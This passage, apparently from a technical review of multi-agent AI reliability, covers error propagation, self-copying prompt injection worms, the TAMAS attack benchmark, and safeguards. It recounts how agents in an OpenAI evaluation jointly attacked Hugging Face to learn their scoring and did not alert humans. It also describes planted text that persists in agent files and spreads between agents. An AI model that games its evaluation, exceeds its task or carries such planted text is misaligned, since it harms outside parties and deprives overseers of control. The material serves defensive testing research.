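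The contagion model predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. In a star with three outer agents, an error at the hub should contribute about 1.7 times as much to early growth as one at an outer agent. The observed final infection rates differed by factors of 10.3 and 6.3. These need not match a prediction about early growth, but a tester who relied on the model would underestimate how much the hub can filter. The model uses one transmission rate for every agent, so it can't represent a hub that rejects most of what the outer agents send while they accept most of what it sends.

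*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested groups of six agents over five rounds and also found more spread in layouts with well-connected agents. The estimated reproduction number, roughly the number of further adoptions that each adoption causes, averaged 1.08, but was 1.21 in networks where a few agents had most of the links.

Xie and colleagues argue that errors also become harder to correct with time. In their timing experiment, a correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 polluted rounds, one at step 4 after 2.9, and one at step 6 after 3.9. This count measures how much erroneous material agents produce before the correction, so it grows as the correction comes later. Late corrections therefore leave more to clean up, but the count doesn't measure whether they fail more often. A tester could check this by making the same correction at different steps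 and comparing how many final reports come out right.

### Measuring each agent's response

Yu and colleagues introduced REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) in November 2026. It uses paired runs to measure how much each agent reduces or enlarges an error, instead of assuming that every agent responds to errors in the same way.

A judge model compares what each agent received with and without the fault, and does the same for what the agent sent. It scores each difference from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual error, hallucination, faithfulness to the source, and relevance to the task. REPA then estimates two sets of coefficients for each agent:

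- **Input coefficients (A)** describe how differences in source material and colleagues' messages combine into a difference in the agent's input.
- **Response coefficients (M)** describe how a difference in the agent's input becomes a difference in its output.

For a fault that passes through two agents in a row, the prediction is:

difference in final output = M₂ × A₂ × M₁ × A₁ × difference at the source

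Suppose there is only one scale, and the altered notes differ from the true ones by 0.6. The analyst reads only the notes, so its A₁ is 1. It gives the range little weight, so its M₁ is 0.5, which halves the difference to 0.3 in its analysis. The writer also has other material, so its A₂ is 0.8 and its input differs by 0.24. It builds its recommendation around the range, so its M₂ is 1.25, which raises the difference to 0.3 in the draft.

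If the fault can travel by several routes, REPA adds their contributions. Suppose the altered notes also go straight to the writer, with an input coefficient of 0.4. This route adds 1.25 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the predicted difference in the draft doubles to 0.6. In a feedback loop, REPA treats each turn an agent takes as a separate step, so it can handle loops with a fixed number of rounds as well as one-way chains, without calculating a spectral radius.

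Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on their six workflows with three Qwen models. They compared REPA with a direct regression, which estimates the final difference from the difference at the source and ignores the steps in between.

| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct regression | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
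| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the method ranked all the test conditions correctly, from least to most affected. REPA's average of 0.84 is far better than the 0.47 for direct regression. But its estimates of effect size were barely better than direct regression's, and an average error of more than 0.2 is large for scores that run from 0 to 1. REPA can therefore help testers decide which faults to test first, but its estimates of how much damage each fault will do are not reliable.

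The same pattern appeared on ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions from seven subjects (such as DNA and Roman history) and three existing question sets. Across the ten groups, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, while the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. On questions about photosynthesis, REPA ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but was off by 0.39 on average.

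### Finding the agent where the fault began

A related calculation works backwards from the bad output to the agent that caused it. When one agent fails, the agents after it often produce bad output too, so the agent whose output changed most isn't necessarily the source. REPA measures the decline in each agent's work and subtracts the part that the decline in upstream agents' work would explain. It then picks the agent with the largest remainder.

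Suppose the analyst and the writer both stop producing anything useful, while the researcher works normally. Each has a local decline of 1. If 90% of a decline in the analyst's work carried over to the writer in earlier runs, the writer's remainder is 0.1. The analyst's remainder is still 1, so REPA correctly identifies the analyst as the source of the error.

In tests, REPA found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the largest local change. It also lowered the false positive rate from 23% to 5%. In a repair test, Yu and colleagues disabled one or two agents and let each method choose one agent to restore to its original instructions. Restoring the agent REPA chose raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged workflows' 32%.

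The fault in the location test was unusually easy to detect. Yu and colleagues switched off the first agent, which then returned a placeholder saying that no answer was available. The judge checked only whether an agent had produced real content, even if that content was wrong, so a researcher agent that confidently reported the wrong driving range would have passed. The result therefore supports using REPA to find agents that stop working, but does not yet support using it to find agents that give wrong answers.

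### One bad input or one bad source

Yu and colleagues found that errors in shared material lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points, while errors at one agent lowered it by 2 to 4, a difference that also matters for test design. Using a stronger model didn't remove the weakness to shared errors. Qwen3.5-122B, the largest model, had the highest accuracy without faults in every configuration, but its multi-agent workflows still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared material was wrong.

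A tester should run both kinds of test and report them separately, because averaging the results would hide the difference between them. The right balance depends on where the pipeline's real errors come from.

The two tests also need very different numbers of runs. By the earlier formula for paired runs, about 60 pairs are enough to detect a drop of 20 points if 25% of tasks succeed only without the fault and 5% only with it. Detecting a drop of 3 points takes more than 1,100 pairs if those shares are 8% and 5%. With a small test, an experimenter could easily detect the harm from the shared error and wrongly conclude that the local one does nothing.

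To help explain the difference, the tester could run a third test, privately giving every agent the same false statement but leaving the true brochure in the shared material. If accuracy recovered, the main problem was the lack of a clean source. If it stayed low, exposing many agents at once was enough to cause the damage.

### How far to trust the judge's scores

REPA's predictions depend on the judge model's scores. Yu and colleagues audited the judge on 200 pairs of outputs, using GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 as references. They had each reference model grade the outputs with two prompts and averaged the results.

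The statistic was a concordance coefficient, which falls when two judges disagree about the size of changes as well as their order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The chosen judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.87 on factual errors but only 0.60 on hallucinations. The two reference models also agreed less with each other on hallucinations (0.75, against 0.93 on factual errors), and less still on faithfulness to the source. All the judges in this audit were models, so it doesn't show whether people would agree with them.

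The audit also doesn't cover the scores behind REPA's main result. Those came from an older procedure in which the judge was told about the planted fault and instructed not to treat that information as evidence. The information may still have biased the judge towards finding traces of the fault throughout the workflow, which would make the scores inside the workflow match the final score more closely. Direct regression used scores from the same procedure and did much worse, so this bias probably doesn't explain all of REPA's advantage. But the result would be much more convincing if it held up with a judge that wasn't told about the fault.

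### Where averages and straight lines fail

REPA assumes that doubling the difference in an agent's input doubles the difference in its output. But with real agents, a larger error can do less harm. An analyst might accept a driving range of 160 miles instead of 150 but reject 1,500 as absurd. REPA doesn't allow negative coefficients, so it can't represent an agent whose output improves as the error becomes more obvious.

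REPA's coefficients are also averages over different faults and starting points. A writer that receives one false copy of the range and one true copy may notice the conflict, but if both copies are false, it may take their agreement as confirmation. Two false copies could therefore do far more than twice the harm of one, but REPA uses the same response coefficients in both cases. The contagion model also averages over all the agents.

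These approximations are less reliable for long pipelines, because small mistakes in the coefficients compound along the path. If each of two agents passes on 10% more of an error than estimated, the prediction is about 17% too low. With ten such agents, it is about 61% too low. Most of the agent experiments here used three to six agents, but in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a median of five recorded steps separated the original fault from its visible symptom, and some runs had eight. The REPA tests also used only Qwen models and fixed workflows, so they don't show how well the method works when a coordinator chooses the next agent during the run.

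A developer should test a predicted ranking on new tasks before relying on it. For the bus pipeline, the developer could inject false ranges at the handoff that REPA ranks as most dangerous, at one it ranks as safe, and at a few chosen at random. If a false range injected at the handoff ranked as safe reaches the final report, the developer should go back to testing every handoff directly.

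## Planted instructions that pass from one agent to the next

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a language model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of its user's. The instructions are part of the request itself in direct injection, and in a web page, email or document that an agent may later open in indirect injection.

If the researcher agent obeys hidden text in a manufacturer's web page, its notes will favour that manufacturer's buses. The analyst receives a slanted finding but no instruction, so it faces the same problem as with any other bad notes. A slanted finding can do enough harm by itself. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a six-agent workflow in which a compliance agent reads a planted instruction to approve every request, and the coordinator passes the approval on without rechecking it.

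Planted text can spread through a pipeline if it also gets the agent that reads it to repeat it. The researcher's notes then contain the instruction, and the analyst faces the same attack that the researcher did, except that the text now comes from another agent in the pipeline. The instruction can therefore reach agents that never read outside material, such as a writer with permission to publish. The planted text can also contain separate instructions for different agents, so that one looks up confidential data and another sends it out.

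### An early demonstration

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a history of these attacks, dates the introduction of prompt injection to September 2022. It counts Morris II, a worm that copied itself between email assistants in March 2024, as the first demonstration of a five-stage attack. Later that year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested self-copying text inside a pipeline.

The first agent in Lee and Tiwari's chain read an email, a PDF or a web page containing planted text, and later agents, such as a summariser and a writer, refined its output. The main tests combined 120 user requests with three attack aims (scams, links to malware and manipulated content), and a further test covered data theft. For comparison, they also used planted text that made the first agent pass on a command without copying the whole text.

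When every agent could read all earlier messages, the self-copying text usually worked better than the comparison text, by about 14% with GPT-4o and by a factor of about three with GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying text's success rate was about 20% lower, but the comparison text rarely got beyond the second agent. In the data-theft test with shared messages, however, the comparison text did about 8% better once there were more than three agents, probably because the self-copying text required each agent to reproduce it as well as do its part of the theft.

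Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5. The failures suggest that GPT-3.5 was worse at carrying out the attacks, rather than better at recognising them. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the planted text in 66% of cases, compared with only 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the text while copying it, did nothing, or made some other error.

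Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents running on GPT-4o met in random pairs and talked. One agent began with the planted text in its instructions. The text took 4.7 turns to reach everyone in a town of 10 agents and 6.3 turns in a town of 20. The times for 30, 40 and 50 agents work out to about 7, 10 and 11 turns, so a town five times as large took a little over twice as long. The number of infected agents rose steeply at first and levelled off as uninfected ones ran out, much as in the contagion models. Since an infected agent can convert at most one partner per turn, the text would need at least four turns to reach ten agents and six to reach fifty, even if it spread every time an infected agent met an uninfected one.

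The spread depended on the towns' memory system, which recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. A plain version of the planted text averaged 1.9 out of 10 for importance, and the infection died out after about three turns. A version that also manipulated the rating scored 10 and spread throughout the towns.

### What has changed since 2024

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that the early demonstrations relied on hand-built attacks and direct messages, and that nothing in them persisted between sessions. Many agents now keep files between sessions and load some of them as instructions the next time they start. Text planted in one of these files can remain there after the conversation that delivered it has ended.

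*AgentWorm* (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a popular framework for autonomous agents. In a successful attack, a single message led an agent to save the planted text in its start-up settings, follow it after a restart, and pass it to agents it met later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and the saved text survived five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked. In tests capped at five handoffs, the text lasted for an average of more than four handoffs when it travelled by web link or add-on skill, but only three when agents had to restate it in messages, because its meaning degraded along the way.

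In *CARI* (2026), an instruction passed through five fresh coding agents in a row, although the only thing each agent shared with the previous one was a file the previous agent had left behind. This happened with both GPT-5.4-mini and Codestral-2508. *CARI* presents the result as evidence that such spread is feasible, not as an estimate of how often it happens. Even if each handoff passed the text on only 55% of the time, five in a row would still succeed about once in 20 tries.

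Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements in *Mind Viruses*. They used an automated search to write text that spreads, testing many versions on agents, then keeping and varying the best. In one setup, a member of a six-agent coding team tried to convert its teammates to a belief. An ideology of AI supremacy took hold in teams running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not in teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more readily. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to convert the others, few agents adopted either kind of idea.

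In the other setup, agents met in pairs and kept only their files, not the conversation, before meeting a new partner. The planted text was an instruction to do something, such as create a file containing an advertisement or run an unknown script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even an agent that began with the text in its own instructions removed it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted the supremacy ideology, was about as susceptible as the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

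Some models now immediately refuse self-copying instructions, but a capable model isn't necessarily resistant. The attacks are also fragile. In a simulated social network, where agents were warier and other posts diluted the message, the same search found nothing that spread, and a different approach had only moderate success with one model. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026.

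### Four outcomes to record

A test of planted instructions should record whether the first agent is taken over, whether it passes the text on, whether the next agent obeys, and whether a harmful action follows. A single attack success rate merges these outcomes. Suppose the planted text is meant to make the bus pipeline email rival manufacturers' confidential bids to an outsider. These three imaginary versions of the pipeline each read 100 documents containing the text, and all have an attack success rate of 16%:

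| Runs in which... | Researcher resists | Analyst resists | Outgoing email restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| the researcher obeys the planted text | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| its notes pass the text on | 19 | 85 | 85 |
| the analyst obeys | 18 | 18 | 80 |
| the pipeline emails the bids | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In the first version, the researcher stops most attacks, but the agents after it obey almost anything that gets through. Replacing the researcher's model with one that always obeyed planted instructions would raise the attack's success rate to 80%. In the third version, the attacker controls most of the pipeline most of the time, and only the restriction on email prevents the harm. If someone lifted that restriction for an unrelated reason, the rate could also rise to 80%.

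The third case matches a result from the *AgentWorm* experiments, in which a filter could block the harmful command while the planted text stayed in the agent's files and kept spreading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls such an agent an "asymptomatic carrier" because it could do harm later if its permissions changed.

Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded why attempts to spread an action failed, and the reasons depended on where the spreading agent kept the text:

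| Spreading agent | Spread succeeded | It didn't pass the text on | The next agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the experimenters | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, text in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, text in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The success rates in the first two rows are similar, but the failures have different causes. A tester who measured only the first handoff would conclude that nearly all the protection came from the next agent's refusal. Later in the chain, infected agents often failed to mention the text, especially when it was in a file they had no reason to consult. Agents with a coding task also tended to get distracted and forget to pass the text on.

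A model that does well at one step can be weak at another. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 100 for security against malicious prompts, but once malicious messages were circulating among the robots, it scored 0.62 for infectiousness and 0.77 for obedience.

The four outcomes don't always occur in order, so the tester should record each one for every agent instead of stopping at the first "no". A researcher that copies a web page word for word passes on the planted text without having obeyed it. An agent may also quote the text as a warning. The text can also keep spreading after it loses its purpose. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' longer chains, a message about AI rights lost its position on rights, yet agents kept inviting one another to join a "chain of minds".

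To avoid real damage, a tester can plant a harmless instruction, such as a request to add a code word to the bus report. But in *Mind Viruses*, harmful content spread less readily than harmless content, so this test may overstate how far a real attack would spread.

### Six attacks in TAMAS

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, covers a wider range of attacks but doesn't test self-copying text. It has five scenarios (news, education, finance, healthcare and law), each with a team of four agents, and includes 300 attacks, 100 harmless tasks and 211 simulated tools. The ten models tested include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, all now old.

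The three configurations are a central coordinator, agents taking turns in a fixed order, and agents choosing who goes next. The last column shows how often each attack succeeded in AutoGen, one of the two software frameworks tested, averaged over the ten models:

| Attack | What the tester changes | Success rate, lowest to highest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Adds a malicious instruction to the user's request | 68% to 82% |
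| Impersonation | Adds a false claim that the request comes from someone in authority | 78% to 82% |
| Indirect injection | Plants an instruction in what a tool or outside source returns | 27% to 56% |
| Byzantine agent | Makes one agent produce wrong or nonsensical output | 44% to 47% |
| Colluding agents | Makes agents work together towards the attacker's goal | 3% to 13% |
| Contradicting agents | Makes agents with similar jobs give conflicting information | 10% to 23% |

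Indirect injection, the attack most like the hidden text in the manufacturer's web page, succeeded about half as often when the agents had a central coordinator as when they took fixed turns. The coordinator gave no such protection against direct injection or impersonation, where the malicious text arrives with the user's request.

Kavathekar and colleagues sort each run into one of four outcomes: the system refuses at once, refuses after a delay, tries to carry out the attack but fails, or succeeds. With GPT-4o and a central coordinator, collusion between agents succeeded in only 2% of runs, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because the system tried and failed in the other 98% and never refused. Some runs that the benchmark counts as failures were also partial successes, in which one colluding agent completed its malicious task and the other didn't.

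Recognising an attack didn't always stop it either. One agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious, then deleted them.

### Combining safety and usefulness

A system that refuses every request is safe from attack but useless. The TAMAS benchmark's Effective Robustness Score therefore combines a safety score, based on how the system responds to attacks, with a usefulness score for how well it does the harmless tasks when nobody is attacking. The published figures match the harmonic mean of the two:

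Effective Robustness Score = 2 × safety × usefulness ÷ (safety + usefulness)

GPT-4o with AutoGen's central coordinator scored 36.52 for safety and 79 for usefulness, for a combined score of 49.95. The combined score is the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is, so a system with perfect safety and no usefulness scores 0 instead of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with fixed turns had the highest safety score of any AutoGen system, 54.46, but it scored only 17 for usefulness, so its combined score was 25.91.

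The score doesn't show whether a system can still do the user's task during an attack, because it measures usefulness only in attack-free runs. It also treats safety and usefulness as interchangeable. A system that scores 40 for safety and 60 for usefulness gets the same result as one that scores 60 for safety and 40 for usefulness, although a council handling confidential bids might much prefer the safer one.

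The safety score also differs from the share of attacks that fail. About 65% of attacks failed against GPT-4o with the coordinator, averaged over the six types, yet its safety score was 36.52. The system evidently gets only partial credit when it tries to carry out an attack and fails. That is sensible, since a more competent model might complete the attack.

The choice of framework can change the safety score more than the choice of model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.29 in AutoGen with fixed turns and 80.70 in a similar sequential setup in CrewAI, where it refused far more often. CrewAI has the higher average score, but with a central coordinator, that advantage comes from Llama alone. Without Llama, CrewAI's average in that setup falls from 37.1 to 30.5, about the same as AutoGen's 30.9 for the same six models.

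### Deviation with no outside attacker

Agents can also lead one another astray when nobody has planted an instruction. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what they did and why. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts.

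OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and while looking for ways to pass anyway, they found they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation would score them.

Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part in it. Agents gave one another assignments, and some pressed others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it", and continued.

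Peer influence probably isn't the whole explanation. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants that joined in the busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 participants wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work, and 21 wanted to help their peers (a participant could have several motives). Many had the same reason to cheat before they made contact. To measure the influence of the messages, a tester would have to run the same agents on the same impossible tasks with and without the message board.

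Very few agents held back. METR describes one that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it, and another that limited its part in the attack but didn't stop. These are examples, not a full count, because METR often looked for ethical hesitation in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts.

A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent called for urgent containment after noticing an exposed key, but it sent the call to the other agents.

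Agents could also restrain each other. When one asked the group whether it should email a dataset's owner, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and warns that those agents made mistakes, so the smaller counts are uncertain.

A test that only plants outside instructions would miss this kind of failure. For the bus pipeline, a tester could have the researcher propose an improper shortcut, such as using a leaked copy of a rival's bid, and give reasons that sound helpful. The tester should give every agent a clear way to alert a person, then record how many agents refuse the shortcut and how many alert someone.

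### A partner that adapts to the checks

A faulty researcher agent misreads footnotes whether or not anyone checks them, but an attacker who learns that the checker looks up driving ranges can alter the price instead. A faulty agent's average error rate is a useful guide to future damage, but when an attacker is steering the agent, the weakest handoff matters more because the attacker can target that handoff.

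A fixed set of attacks can make a pipeline look safer than it is. Suppose a tester tries 50 stock attacks and all fail. The tester could be fairly confident that fewer than about 6% of real attacks would succeed, but only if those were random draws from the same source. An attacker can instead keep changing the wording until something works, then use that version every time.

Lee and Tiwari tested a defence that marks text from other agents with a special symbol. It stopped every attack at first, but after they changed the planted text to get around the symbol, 76% of attacks succeeded. The defence would still have scored perfectly on a benchmark containing only the original attacks.

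The success rate of a first attempt understates the risk wherever an attacker can try again. In the *AgentWorm* tests, attacks on one model succeeded on the first attempt 54% of the time, and 78% of the time when the attacking agent could try up to three more times. Four independent attempts at 54% would have succeeded at least once about 96% of the time, so some of the model's resistance persisted across attempts.

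Adaptive attacks sometimes fail. Papadopoulos and colleagues' search failed against agents that had a short warning about self-spreading ideas. They also found no action, even a harmless one, that would spread among Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. These results are stronger evidence of safety than a fixed set of attacks could provide, but they depend on how good the search was. The main search had also failed to find text that got agents to delete a user's files and pass the instruction on, but the researchers then found such text with another automated method.

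TAMAS uses a fixed set of attacks, so its high success rates are more informative than its low ones. If a fixed attack often succeeds, an attacker can simply reuse it, but a 3% success rate for collusion might rise if the colluding agents could revise their approach. Fixed sets are still useful for comparing two versions of a pipeline, since both face the same attacks.

For an adaptive test, the tester should report how many attempts the attacker had, what it knew about the pipeline's checks, and how far each attempt got. If the developer fixes the weaknesses the test exposed, the attacker needs a new round of attempts against the repaired pipeline, because rerunning the old attacks would only show that those no longer work.

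## Safeguards that have been tested, and what they cost

The simplest repair for a weak handoff is to have an agent check the work being handed over. Huang and colleagues tested two such repairs alongside their methods for making agents faulty. The Challenger is a passage added to each agent's profile that tells it to question what it receives. Without this passage, many agents do only their assigned job, even when they are capable of recognizing that another agent's work is wrong. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds before sending the message on.

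They tried both repairs on two of their six systems, using coding problems. One was the linear system Self-collaboration, which solved these shares of the 164 problems:

| Condition | No safeguard | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Coder's profile rewritten (AutoTransform) | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Coder's messages corrupted (AutoInject) | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

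The paper's headline figure, a recovery of up to 96.4% of lost performance, comes from the middle row. The rewritten profile lowered the system's performance by 32.9 points, and the two safeguards together recovered 31.7 of them. With corrupted messages, they recovered about 93% of the loss. These agents ran on GPT-3.5, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would do as a reviewer, or how well a current faulty agent would hide its mistakes.

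Neither safeguard did much harm when nothing was wrong. The largest loss, 1.6 points, amounts to two or three problems and could be due to chance. But the Inspector needs at least one extra model call for every message, even those without errors.

Coding also suits reviewers unusually well, because the problem statement contains everything they need to check a solution. The checker in the bus pipeline, however, doesn't have the brochure, so it can't correct a plausible but false range in the draft. Reviewers can also be persuaded to drop a valid objection. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent rejected a faulty program, then accepted it with the same fault once the code included a comment saying that the bug had been corrected. Comments of this kind misled all six systems.

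### Checking one claim at a time

Xie and colleagues put the check in the software that carries messages between agents, and gave it a memory. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits each message into single claims, such as "the bus has a range of 150 miles".
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those the software has already confirmed. The software passes a claim that follows from them, blocks one that contradicts them, and treats any other as uncertain.
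3. In the lightest mode, the software forwards uncertain claims with a warning tag. In the balanced mode, it first verifies those that come from influential agents, such as coordinators and summarisers. In the strict mode, it verifies them all, by searching a knowledge base and having a model judge what it finds.
4. If a message contains a blocked claim, the software returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and sends the rest.

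Researchers planted false claims in groups of agents connected as a chain, a mesh or a star, wording the claims plainly, as company policy, or as an urgent security fix. For comparison, they tested agents that reviewed their own output (self-reflection), a guardrail called AGrail that checks whole messages, and a control-flow guard that checks whether each transition between agents is allowed.

| Safeguard | Final result free of the false claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
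|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, lightest | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

In a related experiment, undefended runs used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. Compared with that rough baseline, the lightest mode uses three times as many tokens and the strict mode nearly eight times as many.

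The 89% is an average over all three systems and all three wordings. In the star-shaped system, built with LangGraph, the lightest mode kept out only 58% of the claims worded as company policy. Each of the three modes kept out 77% of the claims worded as security fixes, so the extra verification made no difference for those claims.

Detection did little without blocking and rewriting. When Xie and colleagues removed those two steps but left detection running, only 3.1% of runs avoided the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The detection-only runs still used nearly five times as many tokens as undefended ones. A monitor that only logs warnings would presumably do no better if nobody acted on them.

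The method depends on what is in the knowledge base, which Xie and colleagues built for these tasks. In the bus pipeline, the software could block the false range only if somebody had recorded the winter range or given the software a way to look it up. If its memory ever listed a false range as confirmed, the software would treat the true range as a contradiction and send it back. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

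### Fetching the evidence again

A check can detect missing or damaged evidence without being able to supply the right evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection in a study of 1,098 runs. Execution protection resends lost requests and discards duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether the evidence has the required content and, if not, obtains it again.

| Fault | Success without protection | Protection that helped | Success with it |
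|---|---|---|---|
| Message lost | 0% | Execution | 100% |
| Message delivered twice | 0% | Execution | 100% |
| Part of the evidence missing | 55.6% | Evidence | 100% |
| Identifying details corrupted | 50.0% | Evidence | 100% |
| Outdated message delivered again | 100% | None needed | – |

Execution protection rescued 72 of the 106 runs that failed without protection, and evidence protection rescued the other 34. The two groups did not overlap, so with only one kind installed, the runs in the other group would still have failed.

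The scores were perfect partly because the tasks were easy once the evidence was intact. On a set of forum tasks, the pipeline succeeded 77.8% of the time without any fault. Missing content lowered that rate to 44.4% and altered content lowered it to 33.3%, but evidence protection restored it to 77.8% in both cases. The protection therefore removed the harm from the faults but did not prevent the pipeline's ordinary mistakes.

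The protection also removed errors that did not show up in the final score. In one experiment with the flat layout, where a spare link carries the evidence to the deciding agent, every run with a fault succeeded even without protection. But in 97.2% of those unprotected runs, an agent accepted incorrect evidence along the way, which never happened with protection.

Fetching evidence again works only if the second delivery escapes the fault. Zhou and colleagues tested this by corrupting more and more of the routes, with 18 runs in each condition:

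| What the fault corrupted | Chain, successes with protection | Flat layout, successes with protection |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff only | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and every later delivery of fresh evidence | 0 | 18 |
| Every route, including the spare link | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the chain's check still rejected bad evidence, but every replacement was corrupted too. The flat layout kept working because its spare link was clean. In the third row, no agent could get a good copy, so a stricter check would only have turned a wrong answer into a refusal.

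This protection adds little overhead when it acts only on a failed check. It made two fewer web requests per fault-free run (13% to 15% of the total) than a version that fetched the evidence again in every run, with no loss of accuracy. Its weakness is that the check must specify what good evidence contains. For example, a rule requiring the notes to state a range and a source would not catch a missing footnote about weather conditions unless it also required those conditions.

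### Why one traitor takes four participants

When no agent can check a claim against evidence, several agents can still compare answers. In distributed computing, a participant with a Byzantine fault may send anything to anyone, including different messages to different participants. The name comes from a puzzle by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the classical bound, under which less than a third of the participants can be faulty, so tolerating one faulty participant takes four in total.

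Three agents are too few because a loyal agent can't tell which of the others is lying. For example, a researcher sends a range to an analyst and a writer, who then compare notes. The analyst received "150 miles" from the researcher, but the writer reports receiving "110". Either the writer is lying or the researcher told them different things, and the analyst sees the same messages in both cases.

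A fourth participant, the checker, resolves this. Each of the three receivers tells the other two what it heard, then takes the majority of the three reports it now has. If one receiver lies, each of the others still has two matching reports. If the researcher lies, all three receivers end up with the same set of reports and reach the same conclusion. (Digital signatures relax the bound, because a receiver can then prove what it was told.)

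The bus pipeline has four agents but doesn't meet these conditions. The analyst receives reports only from the researcher, and the writer only from the analyst, so neither has a second report to compare. Adding more agents to the end of a one-way chain doesn't fix this. The bound also concerns agreement rather than accuracy, so if an honest researcher misreads the footnote, the other loyal agents will all agree on the wrong range.

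Catching an honest mistake requires several agents to do the same job separately. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses three copies of an agent that decide each item of the answer by majority vote. If one copy leaves out the range and another leaves out the price, each item still gets two votes and stays in the final answer. But the component that counts the votes can also fail, and adding more copies cannot make the system more reliable than that component.

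### Votes weighted by confidence

A majority vote fails when most of the agents are wrong. Zheng and colleagues try to let a well-informed minority win by measuring each agent's confidence. In one version, they ask the agent for a number between 0 and 1. In the other, they train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Each agent then adopts the answer of any neighbour with higher confidence, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

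In the main test, six of seven agents were "Byzantine". With the classifier, the group answered every mathematics and safety question correctly in every layout. With stated confidence, it answered 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions correctly but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

These results don't overturn the classical bound. The six Byzantine agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as Llama 3 8B beside one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. A malicious agent could claim a confidence of 1. The classifier is harder to fool in that way, but it needs labelled training examples and access to the model's internals, which developers don't have for most commercial models. It was wrong about 5% to 16% of the time in separate tests, and one confidently wrong agent can outweigh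 six others.

The group's answer also doesn't show what each agent concluded. When every agent could communicate with all the others, all seven ended with the right answer. Only three did in a chain, and only two in a star with a weak model at the centre, although the group's answer was still right. A right group answer is enough if the process ends there, but in a pipeline the next agent may act on its own conclusion.

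### Copies that make the same mistakes

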